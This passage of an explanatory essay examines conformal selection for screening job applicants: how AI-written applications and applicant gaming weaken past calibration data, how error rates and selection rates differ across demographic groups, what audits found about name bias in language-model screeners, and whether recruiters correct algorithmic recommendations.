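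Having one past career changer in the records is hardly better than having none. Among 200 records, that person would have a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would fall to about six. If that person was unqualified and scored well, every new applicant who scores lower has a p-value of at least 40%. Each new career changer also has a weight of 80, so even the highest-scoring one has a p-value of 80 ÷ 280, or 29%, and can't be shortlisted when q is 0.1.

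So an employer that relied on WCS here would automatically reject every career changer, however well they scored. It would do better to take them out of the automated step and have recruiters read their applications, at least until it has enough outcomes to compare them with. It should set this rule before the round starts.

### AI-written applications

Weights also fail when the same application no longer indicates the same chance of being qualified. Suppose a score depends only on whether the cover letter is closely tailored to the job. Among 1,000 past applicants, 100 were qualified, and 55 qualified and 5 unqualified people sent tailored letters. After writing tools spread, 100 of the next 1,000 applicants are again qualified, but now 90 qualified and 360 unqualified people send tailored letters.

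Tailored letters have gone from 60 to 450, so their weight is 7.5. Everyone who sent one has a weighted p-value of (7.5 + 5 × 7.5) ÷ 1,007.5, or 4.5%, which is just within the limit for 450 people at a target of 0.1. The employer shortlists all 450, expecting at most 10% to be unqualified, but 80% are. The weights correctly reflected that tailored letters had become more common. But they multiplied both the qualified and unqualified senders in the record by 7.5, when the number of qualified senders had actually grown 1.6-fold and the number of unqualified senders 72-fold.

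Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small online jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes a proposal with one click.

A language model graded proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, giving double weight to the five about tailoring to the job. Proposals copied from the same worker's earlier ones got no points for tailoring. The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 after March 2024. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9, and many scored between 12 and 18, the range that used to win jobs.

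Before ChatGPT, applicants whose proposals were one standard deviation better were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, there was no relationship between proposal quality and this outcome. The later sample was smaller (1,659 hires compared with 8,185) but large enough to rule out an effect as big as the earlier one. This is close to a direct observation of concept shift, although the data cover only applicants who were hired, and only small one-off tasks.

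Employers began to give less weight to tailored proposals. A grade 3 points higher used to go with a 30–40% higher chance of being hired. Galdin and Silbert measured this advantage in two-month windows and found that it started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% once the platform's own tool was out. A score trained and calibrated on 2022 records would have kept favoring tailored proposals.

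Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found the same pattern on the same platform using a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between letter and job post. In 5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 51% after the tool's launch, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%, even though applicants had used the tool for only 17% of letters. These figures measure how employers reacted rather than who did good work, so they are weaker evidence of concept shift than the ratings. Cui and colleagues also found that the weakest writers gained the most from access to the tool, which is why letters became less informative about applicants.

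Some parts of an application lose more of their value than others. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models helped weaker applicants most and made cover letters less informative. But the improvement was mostly in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters, so it did not lead to more interview invitations. A score that weights those passages more heavily than recruiters do would be more vulnerable to this change.

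The tools also change who applies. On Freelancer.com, average applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share from workers who had never been hired there rose from 13% to 21%. Employers now receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in a year, according to a 2025 press report that Cui and colleagues cite. Suppose the pool grows from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of qualified applicants stays at 100. The screen from the first section passes 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people, so its FDP rises from 50% to 68%, even if nobody's application has changed.

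### Applicants who learn to pass the screen

Applicants who know how a score works can raise it without becoming better at the job. If an employer announces that it requires an 80% keyword match, someone with 74% knows that adding a few keywords would get her past the cutoff. Even without an announcement, she can send several versions of her résumé and see which ones get through, if many employers use the same vendor's model or one employer allows repeated applications. A language model can write the versions. Rewording alone can be enough, since language models that screen résumés sometimes give a different result when only the presentation changes.

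Applicants can game conformal selection even though it has no fixed cut-off to publish, because they can still learn what the score rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 past and 1,000 new applicants, and 50 of the new ones are above the cut-off, 5 of them unqualified. Four unqualified past applicants also scored that high, so the estimated FDP is (1 + 4) ÷ 50, or 10%. If 30 more unqualified applicants then rewrite their CVs and get above the cut-off, the true FDP rises to 35 ÷ 80, or 44%, while the estimate falls to 5 ÷ 80, or 6%. The extra high scores affect the estimate just as an unusually good year of applicants would, so the procedure lowers the cut-off and lets in more people.

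Choi shows that a few unqualified applicants can break the cap. The example has 999 unqualified past applicants, 2,000 new ones of whom 80% are unqualified, and q at 0.1, so any shortlist from cfBH0 has at least 20 people. In this worst case, every qualified applicant scores below the whole record. If 1.5% of unqualified people can outscore everyone in the record, about 24 of the new applicants will do so on average. There is an 82% chance that at least 20 will, which is enough to form a shortlist with no qualified people, so the FDR is at least 82%. A longer record makes the problem worse because it allows shorter shortlists, which a handful of people can fill.

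Employers can rely more on information that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, they gave slightly more weight to workers' past reviews after the tool arrived, although Cui and colleagues warn that this favours established workers over newcomers. Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A live test also provides a good score for conformal selection, but the employer has to start a new record for comparison because past applicants never took the test.

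### Checks before the shortlist

The easiest check is to compare where new and past applicants heard about the job, their backgrounds, the length of their letters and the distribution of their scores. In groups of 200, a rise in career changers from 10% to 40% is about seven standard errors and would be obvious. A rise from 10% to 15% is only about 1.5, so many employers would overlook it. The model that estimates weights can serve as a broader test. If it separates old applications from new ones no better than chance, any covariate shift is probably small.

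These comparisons can't rule out concept shift because they don't use data on outcomes. On Freelancer.com, they would have shown that proposals were becoming more tailored, but not that tailoring had stopped predicting good work.

To find that out, the employer needs outcomes from the new pool. Choi recommends evaluating a random sample of the new applicants and using only those people as calibration data for the rest. Because the sample is random, the guarantee is valid no matter what has changed since last year. The employer has to choose the sample size in advance.

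The drawback is that the employer has fewer records to work with. With a sample of 100, 1,000 other applicants and q at 0.1, the shortest non-empty shortlist has 100 people. Adding old records can lower that minimum. If 80 people in the sample are unqualified and the employer adds 199 unqualified people from past years, it falls to 29. But this is safe only if unqualified people still score as they used to, and an employer worried about AI-written applications doubts that they do. Choi derives a correction that makes pooling safe without that assumption, and shows that an employer using it never selects anyone they would not have selected using the random sample alone.

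### Checks after the shortlist, and the wait for outcomes

After the interviews, an employer can compare the share of unqualified people on the shortlist with the target. It shouldn't react to every excess, since some will occur by chance. Suppose 50 people were shortlisted at an estimated FDP of 10%, with past and new pools of equal size. If the applicant pool hasn't changed, the coin-toss reasoning used earlier for a shortlist of 100 implies that the shortlist will include 10 or more unqualified people in about 9% of rounds, and 15 or more in about 1%. An employer that finds 10 therefore has reason to look closely at the next round, and one that finds 15 has reason to stop using the old record.

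An employer can also recalibrate continuously, replacing the oldest records with the newest. Shorter windows adapt faster but contain fewer people, which raises the minimum shortlist size. If an employer evaluates 1,000 applicants a year and screens 1,000 new ones with q at 0.1, a shortlist must contain at least 10 people with a twelve-month window, 40 with a three-month window and 60 with a two-month window. The new records must also include some randomly chosen people whom the screen would have rejected, or they will increasingly over-represent people the score already favours.

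How fast an employer can recalibrate depends on how soon it learns whether applicants were qualified. If "qualified" means a good review after a year, the newest usable records are always more than a year old. In October 2023, six months after Freelancer.com began writing proposals for its users, all of such an employer's usable records would still have come from people who applied before ChatGPT existed. Interview results arrive within weeks, so an employer can use them as an early warning. They won't reveal every change, because applicants who have learned to impress the screen may also have learned to impress interviewers.

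## Errors and selection rates across groups

A cap on the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the share of unqualified applicants on the shortlist as a whole, but it doesn't limit how those errors, or the places on the shortlist, are divided between men and women or among racial groups. The division can be uneven because the score depends on an applicant's group, because the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, or because the score is less accurate for one group.

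### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers test whether a screener treats groups differently by submitting applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name. They first tested human recruiters. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. In a 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the callback gap within employers was 1.6 percentage points.

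Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who recount both experiments, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each, identical except for a Black or a White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A second comparison used men's and women's names. Some of the results were:

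| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by gender, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of White names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

None of the 13 later models favoured White names by a detectable margin, and nine favoured Black names. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in the last stages of training reversed the direction of the gap, but they didn't test this, and the evidence for the older generation's pattern comes from a single model.

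Another audit from the same year found an advantage for men in newer models too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

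Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". Keita and colleagues swapped these descriptions in 300 of the résumés. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, that effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

The audits are hard to compare because one asked for an interview decision and the other for a salary. Earlier audits that Keita and colleagues review also conflict. In a 2024 study, language models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in emails about hiring decisions. In a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés, a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. Another 2025 study added realistic context to the prompt and found interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough*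 (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that adding a name that signalled gender or race lowered the scores some models gave and raised the scores others gave.

An average gap can also be small when individual results vary a lot. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 15% of pairs. By the audit's counts, about 9% of pairs favoured the Black name and 6% the White one, leaving the 3-point gap. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two White names could also get different answers. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were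 unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

An employer therefore can't infer the bias of its own score from a published audit of another model, prompt or task. Conformal selection won't remove that bias. If a model adds a few points to every man's score, past and new applicants remain exchangeable because the model treats both groups the same way. The cap on unqualified candidates still holds, but men get more of the places.

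Deleting names and pronouns would keep them from affecting a model's scores, but it would not make the scores equally accurate for every group. These audits can't test whether accuracy differs between groups, because they have no record of which applicants were qualified.

### What an overall cap hides

Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job. The employer shortlists 100 of them, and 10 turn out to be unqualified:

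| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Unqualified among them | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The shortlist meets a target of 10%, but an interviewer will find that candidates from group B fail six times as often.

The share of selected applicants who are unqualified can differ between groups even if each score is the applicant's true probability of being qualified. Suppose the cut-off is 0.65 for everyone. If most selected applicants from group A score near 0.95 and most from group B score near 0.7, about 5% of those selected from group A and 30% of those selected from group B will be unqualified.

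*A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tests a cap on wrong selections using court data from Broward County, Florida. The data cover 6,172 people who had been arrested, about half of them Black, and record who reoffended within two years. A model selected the people it predicted would reoffend, and the cap limited the share of those selections that were wrong. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the overall share was close to each cap tested, but it was consistently below the cap among Black defendants and above it among everyone else.

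### A separate estimate for each group

Their remedy, fairness-adjusted selective inference (FASI), estimates the FDP separately in each group. Every new applicant gets an R-value, calculated only from people in the same group:

R = [(1 + unqualified past applicants who scored at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)] ÷ [new applicants who scored at least as high ÷ m]

Here n and m are the numbers of past and new applicants in that group. If someone in the same group has a lower score and a lower R-value, the applicant gets that R-value instead. The employer shortlists everyone whose R-value is at most q.

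Suppose the record in the example also contains 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and that 4 unqualified people from A and 6 from B reached the cut-off. The R-value at the cut-off is (5 ÷ 801) ÷ (80 ÷ 800), or 6%, for group A, and (7 ÷ 201) ÷ (20 ÷ 200), or 35%, for group B. With q at 0.1, the employer can lower the cut-off for group A but has to raise it for group B. It might then select 90 people from A, at a cut-off that 8 unqualified past applicants from A reached, and 10 from B, at a cut-off that no unqualified past applicants from B reached. Both R-values would be just under 10%.

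Rava and colleagues prove that the FDR in each group is at most q × γ if past and new applicants are exchangeable. Here γ is the average ratio of the unqualified share among the group's new applicants to the unqualified share among its past applicants, and it is usually very close to 1. When applicants are independent draws from a stable pool, the FDR is at most q, without the factor γ, because FASI then makes the same selection as conformal selection with the clipped V run on each group separately, which has that bound.

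On the Florida data, FASI met the target for both groups and left almost the same number of people unselected as the ordinary rule. In predicting incomes above $50,000 from 1994 US census data, the ordinary rule missed the target for women. FASI met it for both women and men, but selected slightly fewer people at some targets. In simulations with a target of 10%, half of the men were in the class of interest, while the share of women varied from 15% to 85%. The further apart the two shares were, the more the ordinary rule's error rates differed between men and women. FASI kept these rates roughly equal, though they were slightly high at the extremes.

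FASI requires each applicant's group and enough past applicants in every group. Suppose a group has 20 past and 20 new applicants, and two of the new ones are qualified. With q at 0.1, the shortest non-empty shortlist has 20 ÷ (0.1 × 21) people, which rounds up to ten, and at least eight of them would be unqualified. To keep the average unqualified share below 10%, the method must shortlist nobody from this group in most rounds. Dividing applicants by gender, race and age at once would create many groups this small.

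A cap in each group doesn't guarantee the same cap overall. Suppose nobody in either group is qualified, so every non-empty shortlist has an FDP of 100%. With a 10% cap, each group can then have a non-empty shortlist in up to 10% of rounds. If the two groups' results are independent, at least one shortlist is non-empty in up to 19% of rounds, so the overall FDR can reach 19%. The problem shrinks when both shortlists are long and rarely empty.

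### Who benefits from equal error rates

In the Florida example, a wrong selection harms the person selected, because a court may treat them as dangerous when they aren't. Rava and colleagues therefore want groups to share that burden equally. In hiring, a wrong selection gives an unqualified applicant an interview at the employer's expense. Equal error rates may still help group B, since interviewers who see 30% of its candidates fail could start to distrust the rest. But the adjustment in the hiring example reduced the number of qualified people on the shortlist from 14 to 9 for group B and raised it from 76 to 81 for group A.

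The method also assumes that leaving someone unselected does little harm. In Rava and colleagues' framework, people who are not selected get a closer review before anyone makes a decision about them. An employer that rejects everyone below the cut-off without further review does not meet this assumption.

### Why the measures conflict

A screening system can have the same error rate among the people it selects from each group but give qualified applicants from those groups very different chances of being selected. In a 2017 article on predicting reoffending, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that describes the conflict between these two measures exactly.

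Take a group of N applicants. The shortlist contains N × base rate × power qualified people and N × (1 − base rate) × pass rate unqualified ones, where the pass rate is the share of unqualified applicants who reach the shortlist. By the definition of the FDP, the number of unqualified people divided by the number of qualified ones is FDP ÷ (1 − FDP). Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the pass rate gives

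pass rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [FDP ÷ (1 − FDP)] × power

If two groups have the same FDP and power but different base rates, only the base-rate term differs, so their pass rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a shortlist with no errors and one with no qualified people.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. The employer shortlists 80 people from group B, eight of them unqualified. The FDP is 10%, the power is 72 ÷ 200, or 36%, and the pass rate is 8 ÷ 800, or 1%. The employer also wants an FDP of 10% in group A, and can match one more measure:

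| Measure matched | Shortlisted from A | Power in A | Pass rate in A | Share of A shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 200 | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 50 | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Share shortlisted | 80 | 14.4% | 1.6% | 8% |

Matching power makes unqualified people from group A four times as likely to get an interview as those from group B. Matching the pass rate instead makes qualified people from group B four times as likely to get an interview as those from group A. A better score would raise power in both groups, but the conflict would remain as long as the score made any errors.

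The calculation assumes the recorded base rates are correct. If past recruiters marked qualified people from group B as unqualified, the group's true base rate is higher than the recorded one, and part of the apparent conflict comes from errors in the labels.

### The four-fifths comparison

A common check in the United States divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below 0.8, or four fifths, counts as a warning sign.

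In the example with 800 and 200 applicants, the first shortlist passes the four-fifths comparison. The employer selected 10% of each group, 80 of 800 in group A and 20 of 200 in group B, so the ratio of the selection rates is 1. After FASI equalises the error rates, the selection rates are 11.25% and 5%. The ratio falls to 0.44, well below the 0.8 needed to pass.

The identity explains why. A group's selection rate is

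selection rate = base rate × power ÷ (1 − FDP)

When two groups have equal FDPs, the ratio of their selection rates is the ratio of their base rates times the ratio of their powers. In the example with base rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B, equal power gives a selection rate for B that is 0.4 times the rate for A. To raise that ratio to 0.8, the employer would have to select qualified applicants from group B at twice the rate of qualified applicants from group A.

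The comparison does not depend on who is qualified, so an employer can pass it by picking people from the smaller group at random. The same gap in selection rates also lowers the ratio more when few people are selected. A gap of 3 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.97 if the rates are 90% and 87%, but 0.7 if they are 10% and 7%. The callbacks in the 2004 experiment have a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. In small groups, one person can decide the result. If an employer selects 10% of a large group and two of 20 applicants from a small one, the ratio is 1, but if it selects only one of the 20, the ratio is 0.5.

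### When the tests are noisier for one group

Groups can get different results even if their base rates are the same. Cohen and colleagues show that when an employer's tests make more mistakes about one group than another, the employer can't get the same outcomes for both groups while giving them the same number of tests and applying the same rule.

Suppose half of each group is skilled, and a test misclassifies 20% of both skilled and unskilled people in group A and 40% of both in group B. If the employer hires everyone who passes one test, it hires half of each group, so the four-fifths ratio is 1. But it rejects 20% of the skilled people in group A and 40% in group B, and unskilled people make up the same percentages of those hired from each group.

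More testing can remove the difference. If errors are independent, the employer could give group B 17 tests and hire those who pass at least nine, which would classify about 80% of people correctly, the same as one test in the other group. An employer that decides after each result whether to test again would normally drop a candidate who looks less promising than a new applicant. Cohen and colleagues suggest a lower cutoff for dropping people from the noisier group, so that equal shares of skilled people in both groups are wrongly rejected. This takes more tests per hire, but it doesn't require the employer to hire anyone on weaker evidence.

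### Pruning a shortlist for balance

An employer may want a balanced shortlist as well as a cap on its FDR, but a recruiter who drops people by hand can push the FDR above the cap. In *Diversifying conformal selections*, Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a method that avoids this problem, called diversity-aware conformal selection (DACS).

The employer first chooses a measure of diversity. One option is the underrepresentation index, the share of the shortlist that belongs to its least-represented group. With two groups, a list of six men and two women has an index of 0.25, and an even split has the maximum of 0.5. An empty list gets a negative value so that the method avoids returning an empty list when it can.

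DACS starts with the shortlist from ordinary conformal selection and may raise the cut-off further. At any cut-off where it stops, the employer can keep any people above it, as long as their number is at least

minimum length = m × (1 + c) ÷ (q × (n + 1))

where c is the number of unqualified past applicants above the cut-off. The expected number of unqualified new applicants above it is about m × (1 + c) ÷ (n + 1). The minimum length is this number divided by q, so the cap holds even if every person dropped was qualified. Formally, everyone above the cut-off has the e-value (n + 1) ÷ (1 + c), and the FDR is at most q for any shortlist on which each e-value is at least m divided by q times the length of the list.

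In the earlier example with ten new applicants and q at 0.2, ordinary conformal selection shortlisted six people, and one unqualified past applicant had scored above the cut-off. The shortlist must therefore have at least 10 × 2 ÷ (0.2 × 20) = 5 people. If the six are four men and two women, the employer can drop one man, which raises the index from 0.33 to 0.4, but it can't drop two. No unqualified past applicant scored above 0.81, so with a cut-off above that the minimum would fall to three people, but only four of the six scored that high.

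The employer must not compare all possible cut-offs and pick the one that gives the best balance, because this could break the cap. DACS instead moves up the ranking one person at a time:

1. It knows the group of everyone in the ranking, but learns whether a person is a past or a new applicant only when the cut-off passes that person.
2. At each step, it estimates the diversity of the best list it could make now and the diversity it can expect if it continues.
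3. It stops when continuing no longer promises an improvement.

The estimates in step 2 treat past and new applicants who are still above the cut-off as interchangeable, which is nearly true when most people are unqualified. If this assumption is wrong, the shortlist may be less diverse than it could have been, but the cap still holds.

Nair and colleagues tested DACS on the 215 student records described earlier, with gender as the group and a gradient boosting model that did not use gender as an input. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits in two settings: 125 past and 45 new applicants, and 45 past and 125 new. DACS produced more balanced shortlists than ordinary conformal selection at every target in both settings, and the improvement was largest at lenient targets. In some cases its shortlists were much shorter.

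With q at 0.1 and no unqualified past applicant above the cut-off, the minimum list length is four people in the first setting but 28 in the second, where the record of past applicants is short. If ordinary conformal selection returns barely more than 28 people in the second setting, DACS can hardly change the list.

DACS improves the balance only by removing people from the ordinary shortlist at the same q. Dropping a man therefore doesn't give a woman his place, although women already on the list face fewer rivals at the interview. To bring in new people, the employer has to raise q. In three of the six simulated settings, DACS gave more balanced lists at higher values of q. At a q of 35%, these lists were at least as long as the ordinary ones at 5%, but their cap on errors was seven times as high. The algorithm also doesn't specify which members of the larger group to drop, so the employer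 needs a rule, such as keeping those with the highest scores.

Wang and colleagues' method can add people to the shortlist. It runs CSS, which aims for a minimum number of qualified people on the shortlist, separately in each group. They modeled it on the Rooney rule, under which an employer interviews at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. The guarantee requires a lot of data about each group. Suppose an employer has 200 past and 200 new applicants from group B and wants to shortlist an average of five qualified people from the group. With α at 0.1, the CSS formula adds a safety margin of 0.087 to the required share of 0.025, so the cut-off must let through 23 qualified past applicants. If 10% of the group is qualified, only about 20 past applicants are, and CSS can't give the guarantee even if it shortlists the whole group.

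### Better-qualified people who lose within their own group

A score that is accurate overall can also rank people wrongly within a group. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes how this leads an employer to reject people who are more likely to be qualified than others it shortlists from the same group.

Suppose 100 applicants score 0.6 and another 100 score 0.7:

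| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: qualified | Group B: applicants | Group B: qualified | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 44 (55%) | 20 | 16 (80%) | 60% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 70% |

Among all applicants with a given score, the share who are qualified equals that score. But with a cut-off of 0.65, the employer shortlists people from group B who are 50% likely to be qualified and rejects others from the group who are 80% likely to be. This can happen when a feature that signals qualification in group A signals the opposite in group B. For instance, a gap in employment might usually mean dismissal in one group and further study in the other.

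FASI would not help, because it gives each group its own cut-off but leaves the order within the group unchanged. DACS can only remove people.

Okati and colleagues repair the score by merging neighbouring levels until, within every group, a higher level never has a lower share of qualified people. In the example, everyone would get a score of 0.65, so the employer would no longer prefer the weaker half of group B, where 26 of the 40 people (65%) are qualified. Their algorithm finds the way of merging that leaves the most levels, to keep the score as detailed as possible. Simply merging the first pair found in the wrong order can merge more levels than necessary.

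A stronger requirement, that each score correspond to the same probability of being qualified in every group, would also prevent the problem, but merging score levels often can't satisfy it. If applicants from one group are less likely to be qualified than those from another at every level, no merged level can have the same probability for both groups, even if the scores rank applicants correctly within each group.

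A test with US census data used employment as a stand-in for qualification and a simple model trained on 100,000 people. With 15 score levels, more than 30% of people without US citizenship could lose out in this way to someone from their own group, while the risk for people born in the US was almost zero. A model learns mostly from the majority, so its ranking mistakes are more likely to affect a minority. More detailed scores made the problem worse: across all groups, fewer than 5% of people were at risk with ten levels or fewer, compared with more than 12% with 40 levels. The repair made shortlists only slightly longer.

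Okati and colleagues estimated the share of qualified people at each level from another 50,000 people. An employer with 200 past applicants from group B, divided into 15 levels, would have about 13 people per level. The standard error of each share would be up to 14 percentage points, so the employer could easily merge levels that were in the right order or fail to merge some that were in the wrong order.

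### Whether to use protected traits

Most of these methods require the employer to use a protected trait, such as gender or race, when it makes decisions. The employer could use the trait in the score, the calibration or the final selection, and researchers disagree about which of these uses is acceptable.

Rava and colleagues argue that the score should include the trait, because the most informative score uses everything known about a person, and that the employer should correct for unequal errors afterwards, in the calibration. In their simulations, leaving the trait out widened the gap between the groups' error rates. Leaving it out also doesn't reliably hide it, because a model can often infer it from other features. A model given the trait could also rank the people in the last table correctly. The objection is that two applicants with identical applications would get different scores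 because of their gender or race. Nair and colleagues say that basing predictions of job performance on such traits is typically impermissible, and they left gender out of their model. If past recruiters were biased, a model given the trait can also learn that bias more directly.

One argument for using the trait in calibration is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. A common cut-off then treats applicants with the same score alike even if their chances of being qualified differ. But with different cut-offs, an applicant from one group can miss the shortlist with a score that gets someone from another group onto it. Rava and colleagues accept that this could look like discrimination, and prefer to give practitioners R-values with a single threshold. But a single threshold for R-values amounts to different cut-offs for the scores, so an applicant has the same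 reason to object to either. Different cut-offs can also help or harm a minority. FASI raised the cut-off for group B in the example above, whereas Cohen and colleagues would be more reluctant to reject people from a group that the tests measure badly.

Using the trait only in the final selection, as Nair and colleagues do, keeps it out of every judgement about who is qualified. An employer can then tell applicants that their scores didn't depend on gender. However, anyone the method drops to balance the list loses the place because of gender, and may have scored higher than someone who stays.

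Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, and that the newer models' preference for Black and female names is no better than the older preference for White men. Their argument is persuasive for their test, which used identical applications, but it doesn't settle what an employer should do when the same application or score goes with different chances of success in different groups.

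Measuring errors by group is easier to defend than any of these adjustments, because it doesn't change any applicant's result. The employer must still record the trait, separately from the data used for scoring or shown to recruiters. Without that record, the employer in the first example would know that 10% of its shortlist was unqualified, but not that the figure was 5% in one group and 30% in the other.

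## Opaque scores, repeated rejection and the law

An employer can use error rates by group to see how its mistakes are distributed, but not to explain to an applicant why they were rejected. Conformal selection can't provide that explanation either, because it works with any score, including one that nobody can explain.

### What an honest rejection letter would contain

In the ten-applicant example from the second section, the highest-ranked applicant who missed the shortlist scored 0.60. The employer could truthfully tell her that two of the nine unqualified people in its records scored higher than she did, which gives her a p-value of 0.15, above the limit of 0.14 for her place in the ranking. That wouldn't explain why the model gave her 0.60, and she couldn't check the records, which are about strangers.

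An error in those records can decide her result. One of the two people who outscored her had a score of 0.62. If the employer had wrongly recorded that person as unqualified, correcting the error would lower her p-value to 0.10 and put her on the shortlist, along with the applicant who scored 0.50. She would have no way of finding out that a mistake in someone else's file had kept her off the shortlist.

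Telling her that she needed a better application can also be wrong. In that pool, a score just above 0.62 would have been enough. But if three weak applicants had replaced three of the strong ones, as in the earlier variation, the shortlist would have been empty even if she had achieved the highest possible score.

A skills test with a published pass mark avoids these problems. An applicant who gets 55 points when the pass mark is 60 knows what she lacked, and her result doesn't depend on anyone else. If an employer uses the test result as the score in conformal selection, the score is easy to explain, but the cut-off still depends on the records and on the other applicants.

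### What an employer could disclose

Employers could still tell applicants much more than they usually do:

| Disclosure | What an applicant could contest |
|---|---|
| The outcome that counts as "qualified" | Whether it measures the job or only a recruiter's opinion |
| The target q, and when the employer set it | Whether the employer changed it after seeing the results |
| The dates and size of the calibration data, and whom they cover | Whether the job has changed since, or the data include only people the employer hired |
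| Error rates by group, including qualified people rejected | Whether the screen works worse for people like her |
| The facts the software extracted from her application, and those that mattered most | Factual mistakes, such as a degree that the parser missed |

The last row is the most useful to an individual, because she can prove that she has the degree. The others mainly help people challenge the system as a whole. The target q alone could mislead applicants, who might take a q of 0.1 to mean that only 10% of qualified people are rejected. An employer that publishes q should therefore also publish its estimate of the share of qualified people it rejects, which requires evaluating some rejected applicants.

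Employers have a reason to be careful about disclosing which features affected a score, because applicants can use that information to game it. They could reduce this risk by telling each applicant about her own result after the round instead of publishing the model.

A person with the power to offer an interview has to read the application on appeal, because running the software again would usually give the same answer. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone who gets an interview this way, which affects the employer's statistics but has no bearing on whether the appeal is justified.

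### Whether recruiters correct the machine

Many employers say that their software only makes recommendations and that a recruiter decides. This protects applicants only if recruiters notice bad recommendations.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants who were not professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two White and two non-White candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without recommendations, participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. When a simulated AI favoured the White candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When it recommended only one group for these jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. In some conditions,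 even people who considered the recommendations poor shifted a long way towards them.

Professionals were less compliant, but in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported that participants largely ignored the advice. The fair AI still reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

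Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did correct some of the imbalance in their software's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters looked for candidates in a CV database. Recruiters could check a list of 100 AI recommendations or skip it and search for themselves. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers divided the proportion of women selected by the proportion of men selected, so that 1 means parity:

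| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who checked the list reached a ratio of 0.79 among the people they contacted from it, and 0.88 among those they then found on their own. But they chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ. The data also don't show who was qualified, so a ratio closer to 1 doesn't prove the decisions were better.

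The Danish recruiters could search the whole database. A recruiter who sees only a shortlist can remove unqualified people but can't add back a qualified applicant the screen rejected. The screen from the first section rejects 820 of 1,000 applicants, including ten who are qualified. A recruiter would need almost 14 hours to read those 820 applications at a minute each, roughly the time Wilson and colleagues allowed, and might still miss some of the ten.

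### Ten employers with the same score

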